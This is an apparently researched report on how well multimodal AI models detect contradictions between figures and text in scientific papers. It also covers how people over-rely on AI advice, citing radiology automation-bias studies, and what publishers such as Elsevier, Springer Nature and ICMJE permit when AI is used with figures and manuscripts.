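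This result is worse than the multiple-choice scores would suggest. In PRISMM-Bench, GPT-5 identified 63.8% of inconsistencies when given the relevant parts of each paper, but it was told that there was an inconsistency and chose from four descriptions of it. In the later study, the models had to write the description themselves as part of an open-ended review. The two studies also used different models and papers, so the gap between 63.8% and 15.5% doesn't measure the effect of the question format alone.

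### Letting the model choose

A reviewer who doesn't know where the error is can't tell a model which figure to check, but the model might be able to choose figures to check itself. Zhang and colleagues tried this in two stages. The model first ranked the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims and noted what the caption and the text said about each. It then received its top three again, with the pages they were on, and checked them for contradictions.

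This used twice as much text and image input and output as an ordinary single review, but the diagnosis rate was about the same, at 4.8%. The flawed figure ranked in the top three in only 34.4% of runs. That isn't very surprising, since authors probably check their main result more carefully than a diagram on page 5, and the figures were ranked by importance when perhaps they should have been ranked by signs of error.

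Even when the top three included the flawed figure, the models diagnosed the contradiction in only 4 of 64 runs. When the researchers named that figure and asked for a consistency check, the models diagnosed 13 of the same 64. Checking three figures at once may have made the models less thorough on each, but the researchers had not planned this comparison and the numbers are small.

A user could instead name every figure in the paper, with a separate request for each. A paper with ten figures would need ten requests, which is affordable. The study did not test this, and its results can't predict how well it would work, because the researchers never named a sound figure in their requests. The models raised a concern about the named figure in 82.3% of reviews. If they do so equally often for sound figures, a user who names all ten will get about eight complaints and will have to work out which,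 if any, matter.

### Text alone is not enough

For 20 of the 31 papers, the evidence of the contradiction was only in the drawing, for example in the route of an arrow, the shape of a curve or the height of a bar. When the researchers gave the models the text of these papers with a placeholder for each figure, none of the 120 reviews diagnosed the contradiction. The rate was 1.7% when the models received page images, and 15.8% when the researchers also named the figure. For the other 11 papers, where the text also contained the evidence, 6.1% of the text-only reviews diagnosed the contradiction.

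The models still alleged contradictions without the images. A separate AI panel, without the answer key, judged that 36.0% of the text-only reviews alleged some contradiction in the paper, while only 2.2% of them diagnosed the documented one. Some of the other allegations may have been correct, since a paper can contain more than one contradiction and some can be found in the text. But an allegation is not necessarily a correct diagnosis, and anyone who uploads a paper to a service that extracts only its text could receive many such allegations.

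### Differences between the models

The averages hide large differences between the six models. The first two columns of results below come from the 1,445 open-ended reviews. The last two come from the later run, which had 31 reviews per model for each request.

| Model | Mentioned the figure | Diagnosed the flaw | Diagnosed, later run | Diagnosed, figure named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 45.2% |
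| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses. The other five models together diagnosed the contradiction in 0.8% of their reviews, so the overall rate of 3.3% does not represent any of the six models well. GPT-5 mini mentioned the flawed figure far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but never diagnosed the flaw, which is another reason not to treat a detailed discussion of a figure as a sign that the model checked it.

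The study ran the GPT models at low reasoning effort, which probably held them back. In PRISMM-Bench, raising GPT-5 from minimal to high effort lifted its average score from 44.0% to 53.9%. The study used GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5 only to grade or audit reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than the rest, so the strongest models of December 2026 may miss fewer than 97% of contradictions, but how many they miss is unknown.

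### Checkers that look for any kind of error

Several AI systems check whole papers for errors of all kinds. In published tests, the best of them catch well over half of the errors, most of which are in the text.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors affected citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The researchers made every change in the LaTeX source, the typed file that generates the paper, and did not alter any figure images. The closest they came was changing a reference so that it pointed to the wrong figure. In another paper, they changed a value in the abstract from −1.5 to −5.1, while the main text, a table and a figure still put it near −1.5. The new value contradicts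 the figure, but a checker could find the error by comparing the abstract with the main text or the table.

The share of errors that the models caught depended on the model and on the instructions:

| Model and instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
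| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with software that checks calculations and retrieves cited papers. It caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine learning errors.

Detailed instructions helped a lot here, whereas an instruction to look for contradictions barely helped with the 31 papers. The two findings are compatible. The detailed instructions ran to 978 lines and spelled out particular checks, such as matching every mention of a figure or table to the real one and comparing numbers that appear in several places. With a general request for consistency, the model has to generate such checks itself. A similarly specific list for figures, covering each legend, axis and arrow, might work better than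 the general request, but neither study tried one.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did include figures in their checks. Their checker uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in a paper, and then again to weed out false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers. The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They had picked those 60 from papers with at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so the share could differ for papers in general.

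To measure how much the checker misses, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60.0% of all the mistakes and 61.9% of those in tables and figures. There is no separate result for figures, and the combined category includes mistakes that a model can find by reading, such as a table that lists 1,000 optimisation steps when the text reports 500. Some of the checker's false alarms came from optical character recognition, the conversion of page images into text, which in one case dropped a square root sign. A checker that depends on this conversion may get no information about the bend in a curve or the direction of an arrow, so the 61.9% could largely reflect success with tables.

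Google released a public checker, Deep Review, on 14 October 2026. According to Buntz (2026), in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*, it looks for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims. It divides a document into sections, devotes more computing to the difficult ones, and returns comments attached to the text in 10 to 20 minutes. An earlier version gave feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts in pilots at computer science conferences. Torres (2026), in the newsletter *No. 030*, reports that this version found 26 of 29 known errors in proofs (89.7%), compared with 16 (55.2%) for a single request to Gemini. Some users also complained that it had challenged correct proofs. Because the test used only proofs, it doesn't show how well the tool checks figures. Feng (冯, 2026) reports in *AI同行评审即将登场* that Springer Nature is testing an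 assistant, developed with Google DeepMind, that should help reviewers analyse charts and images as well as text.

Different checkers tend to miss different errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several on ten papers with 100 planted errors. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort caught 71, the most of any single system, and the commercial service Reviewer3 caught 30, the fewest. All the systems together caught 93. GPT-5.4 caught fewer errors at high reasoning effort (56) than with no reasoning (60). Combining systems also combines their false alarms, so someone has to sort through a longer list.

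These tests differ widely in how much they reveal about figures:

| Test | Errors | Share caught | Were figures tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 planted | 11–81% for the models in the table above | No images altered |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | 60.0% | Yes, but only combined with tables |
| Deep Review's earlier version, in Torres | 29 in proofs | 89.7% | No |
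| Zhang and colleagues | 31 real contradictions | 3.3%, or 20.4% with the figure named | Yes |

The low rates in the last row have several possible causes besides the difficulty of reading figures. The papers' authors had already missed the real contradictions, whereas some planted errors were deliberately obvious. The reviews also had to identify one particular flaw in each paper, and half of the models were small or inexpensive. Still, a user checking a figure should not expect the success rates these tools achieve with equations and numbers.

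### Duplicated and AI-generated images

Journals also use separate software to look for images that authors have duplicated, manipulated or generated with AI. This software typically compares images with one another and with published ones, including rotated or cropped copies, or searches for the statistical traces that editing and image generators leave. It could catch a photograph of cells reused from another experiment, even if the photograph appeared to match the caption and text, but it would not flag the diagram with the misplaced photograph, because nothing in that image is fake. Recent research has begun to combine the two tasks. *THEMIS* (2026), a test of how well multimodal models detect fraud in scientific papers, includes questions about whether the text contradicts the numbers or the trend in a figure. The answer options include being unsure, and a model that reports a contradiction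 must identify the sentences responsible.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose an editor has a model check 1,000 figures, one at a time, and 5% of them contradict the text. The model catches 20% of the contradictions, about the rate in the study of 31 papers when the figure was named. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound figures, a rate that study did not measure.

Of the 50 flawed figures, the model flags 10 and misses 40. It also flags 47.5 of the 950 sound ones on average, so about 17% of its roughly 58 flags are correct. Of the about 942 figures it leaves unflagged, 40 (4.2%) are flawed. Any given figure had a 5% chance of being flawed before the check, so the absence of a flag barely lowers that chance.

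In general, if p is the share of figures that are flawed, s the share of flaws that the model catches and f the share of sound figures that it wrongly flags, then:

chance that a flag is right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

chance that an unflagged figure is flawed = p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Flawed figures | Flaws caught | Sound figures flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged figures that are flawed |
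|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |

In the third row, the model flags sound figures as often as flawed ones, so its flags don't help a reader tell them apart. This is a realistic danger. When the researchers named the flawed figure, the separate AI panel found that 44.1% of the reviews alleged a contradiction, but the graders accepted only 20.4% as diagnosing the documented one. At least 23.7% of the reviews therefore alleged something else. This is not a false-alarm rate for sound figures, because some of those allegations may have been correct and all of them came from papers with a known flaw. Still, it suggests that a 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic when a user simply asks a model to review a named figure. A stricter request, such as requiring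 the model to quote the sentence and describe the mark that contradicts it, might lower the rate.

The share of flawed figures is also uncertain, but 5% is plausible. About 9% of the flags in Bianchi and colleagues' study concerned tables and figures, or 0.43 per paper. If a paper has ten tables and figures, that is about 4% of them. Peer reviewers notice fewer. Selch and colleagues report that reviewers pointed out at least one inconsistency in 17.0% of the papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. If every submission had ten figures and tables, and each of those 17.0% had one inconsistency, that would be about 2% of all figures and tables.

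Many published results look much better than 17% because they measure something else. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, but their rate is the share of flags that are clearly wrong. In the first row of the table, that share would be 83%, although the model flags only 5% of sound figures. Their systems could flag any problem in a paper, and papers contain many small ones. GPT-5 flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked. A flag is much more likely to be right when errors are that common than when only one figure in twenty has one.

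Flags that are right 17% of the time can still save work. If a person needs five minutes to compare a figure with the text, checking all 58 flagged figures takes just under five hours and finds 10 contradictions. Five hours spent on figures chosen at random would find about 3. To find all 50, the person would have to check all 1,000 figures, which takes 83 hours, because the other 40 contradictions are among the 942 figures the model didn't flag.

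## Do researchers check AI output before they trust it?

Researchers often don't check AI output before they trust it, judging by how people treat it in similar tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving researchers a model's flawed account of a published figure and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. The closest evidence comes from people assessing AI summaries, extracted facts, charts and medical scans.

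Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what people do with its output. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate the two because each can go wrong in its own way. People who trust a system too much tend to over-rely on it, accepting answers that a check would have shown to be wrong, while those who trust it too little may reject help that would have improved their work.

People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In the experiment reported in *Do as AI say*, doctors read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, yet wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses significantly less accurate regardless of its label.

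People can also trust AI too little. In a Swedish screening trial with about 55,000 women, an AI system read mammograms alongside two radiologists. According to DOTmed, clinicians called back 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only a radiologist had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. The gap suggests that clinicians were reluctant to trust the AI, though many of their dismissals were no doubt correct. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms people, but they have also seen clinicians unconditionally trust predictions that the research team knew to be wrong.

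### Trust in unchecked summaries

CoSLR is an AI system for systematic reviews, built mainly on GPT-4o. It drafts research questions, a search strategy and a report, and it stops at three checkpoints until the user approves the search, selects the papers and accepts the final text. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try CoSLR for about 15 minutes each, then asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

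On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 of the 63 participants answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. The average of 3.02 was the lowest for any positively worded question in the survey. Of the 40 participants who called themselves researchers, 30.0% answered 4 or 5, compared with 43.5% of the other 23, but with groups this small the survey could detect only a large difference. People who expected CoSLR to save them more time also tended to trust it more, though the correlation was weak (0.30).

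The result is easy to overinterpret. "Additional" checking could mean checking beyond the three checkpoints, in which case a rating of 4 suggests less carelessness than it first appears to. Nobody measured the accuracy of CoSLR's summaries, so the trust may have been reasonable. About 70% of the participants also wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand, which suggests they did not want to skip checking. The study is more useful as evidence about checkpoints. A user can pass each one in CoSLR with a single confirmation, without reading what they are approving.

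### What people accept when they do check

Irons and colleagues asked 162 members of the general public to mark facts extracted by an AI model as correct or incorrect. The model had extracted five facts, such as the location of the study and its main finding, from each of three popular articles about endangered animals. The researchers then replaced some of these with plausible false ones, so that about 30% of what participants saw was wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

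The first five rows of the table are the study's averages. The last three are calculated from the study's accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
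| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or confidence, and the group using AI explanations was the fastest. But that group accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. It kept up its overall accuracy only because most answers were right and it accepted nearly all of them. If a research team had filled a data table with the answers each group accepted, about one entry in five would have been wrong with the AI explanations, compared with one in eleven with the paragraphs.

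The paragraphs also had a drawback, since that group rejected about one right answer in six. In a systematic review, rejecting a right value is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one, because reviewers check rejected values again, while accepted values go into the analysis.

Irons and colleagues told the model that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against false ones anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model asked to argue both sides might do less harm. Participants given the paragraphs or the explanations couldn't open the article, which a researcher normally could. The analysis left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting material, so the results describe people who had looked at it. Among them, acceptance of the answers rose with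 trust in the AI that had produced them (a correlation of 0.57), but had no detectable relation to trust in the supporting material.

For short facts such as a location, the kind of support people had made no significant difference to their accuracy. On harder questions, which asked for lists or summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with AI explanations. The second result is more relevant to figure profiles, which are closer to summaries than to short facts.

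### Sceptics who didn't check

People can doubt a model's output and still not check it. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts of film or car data. Over 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced 178 charts and did not flag a problem with any of the 42 that were unusable or hard to use. Eight participants voiced doubts about its output, and one said it could get "pretty big things wrong". Yet the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data, mostly by asking ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the numbers.

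That count is probably a little low, because someone who silently compares a sentence with a chart may not show up in a conversation log or an interview. The tasks also had no consequences, and researchers have more reason to check when their names will be on the paper. But the method alone doesn't explain the low count, because participants rated their own intention to verify at only 2.93 out of 5.

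Participants mostly judged ChatGPT by how well it seemed to follow instructions and how clear the charts looked. Neither check would have exposed one of the worst problems in the study. Two participants made nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time but saw opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages for one and yearly totals for the other. Participants also wrote down 11 false conclusions, none of them copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from badly designed charts, so a person can ignore the model's text and still be misled by its charts.

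### Experts given wrong advice

Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. The best evidence concerns automation bias among radiologists, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contradictory information. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

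| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally when the AI's suggestions were right, so experience made a visible difference only when the suggestions were wrong. Even radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience misjudged over half of those cases. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Separating the two effects would require unaided readings. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing users the system's confidence as a safeguard. That would work only if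 the confidence were well calibrated, and for multimodal models it often isn't.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted the same 60 cases, first without help and then six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The cases deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers (about ten) working alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

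Eye-tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on fewer points per second when they had the AI (0.44 against 0.47). Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, but the difference is small and seems unlikely to explain the whole fall.

By contrast, readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% when they worked alone. They still got most of these cases wrong, but they may have found it easier to dismiss a mark they could inspect than to search where there was no mark. Reading also took longer when there were more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. The study was a small pilot with one company's software, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and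 AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

In figure checking, a report of "no contradictions found" is the worrying counterpart to a missed cancer. Models miss most contradictions between figures and text, so such a report is weak evidence that there are none, but it could well make a peer reviewer check less carefully.

The size of the effect varies considerably in other studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes six breast radiologists in Milan who read 200 mammograms with AI advice, not knowing that researchers had shifted 30% of the advice by one category. They followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries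 of the brain. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of ratings, down from 63.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. With only 30 ratings per group, this result is encouraging but far from proof that experts are immune.

Wrong advice can also change a decision without changing how someone reads the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the estimate. A scientist could read both curves in the invented panel A correctly and still accept a model's wrong answer about whether they support the paper's claim.

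However, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a human colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. People may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. But final accuracy was lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. AI advice that does harm when it is wrong can still help on average if it is right often enough. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 examinations, radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with AI than without.

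### From mammograms to research figures

These percentages don't carry over to research figures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' percentages directly even to ordinary mammography, partly because the AI was simulated. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) applies the mammography findings to ultrasound but treats this as an extrapolation, and ultrasound is much closer to mammography than a dose–response curve is.

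Researchers might be better placed than radiologists to check AI output in some respects, because anyone can measure where a line on a graph crosses 50%, while deciding whether a shadow on a mammogram is suspicious takes judgement. Researchers also usually have no patients waiting, and they can compare the model's answer with the caption and methods section.

But a radiologist has to look at the scan, whereas someone who asks a model for a summary may be doing so to avoid studying the figure. The model's advice may also be worse. A 30% error rate would be far too high for screening software, but multimodal models without image tools have done worse than that on specialist charts. And the radiologists mostly saw a category or a mark, while a multimodal model produces fluent paragraphs. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluent language could plausibly worsen automation bias, but its review found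 no direct test of this.

The direction of the effect probably transfers, as does its dependence on difficulty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. If that holds for figures, researchers will catch a misread bar more often than a misread dose on a logarithmic axis, where a small error in position also produces a larger error in the value.

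### Why a wrong reading sounds right

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, point out that GPT-4V could support a wrong observation about a figure with background knowledge that was valid in another context, or attach irrelevant knowledge to a correct observation. They worry that such plausible answers will easily mislead users who lack the relevant expertise.

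Suppose a model swaps the two lines in panel A and writes that mutant cells die at a tenth of the dose that kills normal ones. It adds, correctly, that mutations which disable DNA repair make cells more sensitive to drugs that damage DNA. A biologist who knows this may find the account more convincing, though it doesn't show which line represents the mutant cells. Looking up the background would confirm it but wouldn't expose the swapped lines, because that error concerns this figure alone.

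Someone who works with such curves could check the account against the legend in a few seconds. A person who asked for help because they can't read the plot can judge the answer by little except how sensible it sounds. The novices in Lee and colleagues' study were in an even worse position, because ChatGPT had also drawn the charts they could check its interpretation against.

Asking AI for more explanation does not reliably help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. AI can also give the right answer but misdescribe the figure in its explanation, so a reader may accept a false value because the conclusion is correct.

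### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett make a broader argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Most of their concern would remain even if the models were accurate.

Messeri and Crockett draw on cognitive science research into how people overestimate what they know. For example, people rate their understanding of a zip or a flush toilet lower after trying to explain how it works. People overestimate their understanding partly because they mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools encourage the same mistake, because scientists see them as tireless, objective partners that make up for human limits. Scientists may then believe that they understand a subject more deeply than they do, that they are exploring every question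 when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, and that the tools have no point of view. As more scientists depend on the same tools, fewer will work differently enough to notice what is missing. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists could end up producing more research while understanding less.

Someone who reads an accurate description of panel A could easily feel that they had studied the panel itself. If they tried to sketch it, they might find they didn't know whether the curves separate at low doses or only at high ones.

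Relying on AI resembles the delegation that science has always depended on. Few biologists could rebuild their microscope or rederive their statistics, and nobody thinks this makes their understanding an illusion. Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that a model nobody understands can still contribute to knowledge if scientists use its output as a lead and then justify the result by other means. This is a strong argument for using AI to read figures as long as somebody does justify the result, but the experiments above give reason to doubt that people usually do. Delegating to a model also differs from delegating to colleagues, who tend to make different mistakes when they read the same figure. Thousands of readers who consult one model may all receive the same mistake.

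Evidence on the collective part of the argument is indirect. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a nearly 5% contraction in the range of topics scientists studied. This fits the warning about narrower questions, although it is only a correlation and publication records don't measure what anyone understood.

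Marai and colleagues take a middle position that depends largely on when AI is used. They approve of exploring a concept with AI after attempting the problem, but they list replacing reading with summaries among the uses that damage skills.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Islam and colleagues suspect a similar tension in CoSLR, whose single-click checkpoints require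 far less effort.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also makes people reject more of that advice when it is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, seeing its advice either from the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first took no longer over the task, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful.

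Seeing an AI's output can raise people's confidence for bad reasons even when they have already recorded their own answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists recorded their own reading and then saw the AI's. When they changed a category, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, which adds no new evidence about the image.

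In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's. He considers this the protection that takes the least effort. It adds little work for radiologists because they have to read the scan anyway, which may be why Fogliato and colleagues found no loss of time. A researcher who wants summaries of fifty figures would have to read all fifty, and would lose most of the time that the model was supposed to save.

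Lee and colleagues add that such methods assume the user can form an independent judgement. A novice who misreads panel A's logarithmic axis as linear would commit to 55 micromolar for the mutant cells, and might then reject a model's correct answer of 32 micromolar.

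## What do publishers and funders allow, and who is responsible?

Publishers nearly always hold the person who uses an AI model's output responsible for the errors in it. Their rules on uploading figures vary more, depending on whether the figure is already public, whose it is, and what the AI company does with the file.

### Reading a published figure

Publishers write their AI rules for authors, peer reviewers and editors. A reader who asks a model about a published figure only to understand it therefore has nothing to declare, and is solely responsible if the answer is wrong.

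The rules begin to matter when a researcher uses the AI's answer in a new paper. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, allows authors to use AI to summarise research literature while preparing a manuscript, but requires them to verify the output and declare the tool.

Copyright also limits what readers can upload. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* tells users not to put "copyright-protected information" in prompts. This rule is more workable if it means that users need permission, which an open licence provides. A literal ban would exclude almost every recent figure, because open-access papers are under copyright too. Under CC BY, a common open-access licence, anyone may copy and adapt a paper's contents if they credit the source. The CC BY notice on the *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence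 synthesis* by Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) covers the article's images unless a credit line excludes them, so a figure reprinted from another paper may need separate permission. Whether readers can upload a figure from a subscription journal depends on the publisher's terms and national copyright law.

### Drafting a legend

Both publishers let authors use AI to help write figure legends. Springer Nature classifies uses by risk instead of by tool. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), from August, permits "green" uses such as polishing language. It permits "amber" uses, which may influence interpretation, if authors oversee, verify and disclose them. These include drafting explanatory summaries and explaining statistical results in plain language. It forbids "red" uses, such as presenting AI-generated conclusions as a person's own.

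The invented panel A shows survival curves for normal and mutant cells. Using a model to tidy the wording of its finished legend would be green. Having the model look at the panel and write what it shows would probably be amber. If the model also suggested that mutant cells pump the drug out, and the authors presented that as their own conclusion, the use would be red.

Some boundaries in Springer Nature's guidance are unclear. The publisher lets authors use AI to explain statistical results but tells them not to use it to "interpret data", and the two rules are hard to reconcile. It rates language polishing green and describes disclosure only as good for trust, but further down the same page it tells authors to declare AI copy editing.

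Elsevier requires authors to declare their use of AI, naming the tool, its purpose and the extent of their oversight, and prints the declaration in the article. Authors needn't declare basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation. They also needn't declare AI features in specialist assistive technology if they use them only for accessibility. That exemption may not cover a blind author who asks a general-purpose chatbot to describe a graph.

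Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a separate section on AI in January 2026. That section, *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, asks authors to disclose which tool they used and why, and makes humans responsible for the accuracy of anything the tool helped generate.

Stricter rules apply if the author wants AI to change the figure as well as describe it. Elsevier would let authors use AI to help redraw panel B, the bar chart, if the new version comes directly from the data by a reproducible method that they report. Authors may not use AI to edit a microscope photograph, even to adjust the brightness, and must use established image-processing software instead.

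### Why an unpublished figure is different

Uploading an unpublished figure to an AI tool may reveal a result before its authors have announced it, which is not a risk with published figures. Peer reviewers also receive unpublished figures in confidence. Elsevier warns that many AI tools store what users upload, and that some of this material may be reused or used to train models.

Elsevier counts a tool as private only if it keeps content no longer than the service requires, does not train on it and does not share it with third parties, so switching off training is not enough on its own. Paid and institutional versions are more likely to qualify, but users still have to read the terms. Springer Nature notes that some institutional versions of software for detecting AI-written text keep uploads and train on them.

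Authors can usually choose to upload their own figures, though co-authors may have a say. Elsevier requires them to check that the AI company's terms give it only the rights it needs to provide the service and won't restrict later publication. Reviewers can't make that choice for the authors. Images of identifiable patients also raise data protection questions, whoever uploads them.

### Reviewing a confidential manuscript

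The publishers disagree most about peer review. ICMJE's *B. Use of AI by Reviewers* leaves the decision on AI use to each journal. Editage's *The ICMJE recommendations on AI* reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a funder, banned generative AI in peer review in June 2023. NIH reviewers assess grant applications, which often contain unpublished figures. The rule may have changed since 2023, so grant reviewers should check the current one.

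| Rules | Can a reviewer give an unpublished figure to an AI tool? | What must the reviewer disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | No, not even to a private tool | Tool and purpose, for permitted uses |
| Springer Nature | Sometimes, in a secure or institution-approved tool | Any AI use |
| ICMJE | Only as the journal's policy or permission allows | Any AI use, to the journal |
| NIH (June 2023) | No | Nothing, since no use is allowed |

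Elsevier, Springer Nature and ICMJE all leave the reviewer responsible for the content of the review. Elsevier's ban covers "any part" of a manuscript, which would include a single cropped panel. Reviewers may use private AI tools to improve the wording of a report or search for background literature, but not to check a figure.

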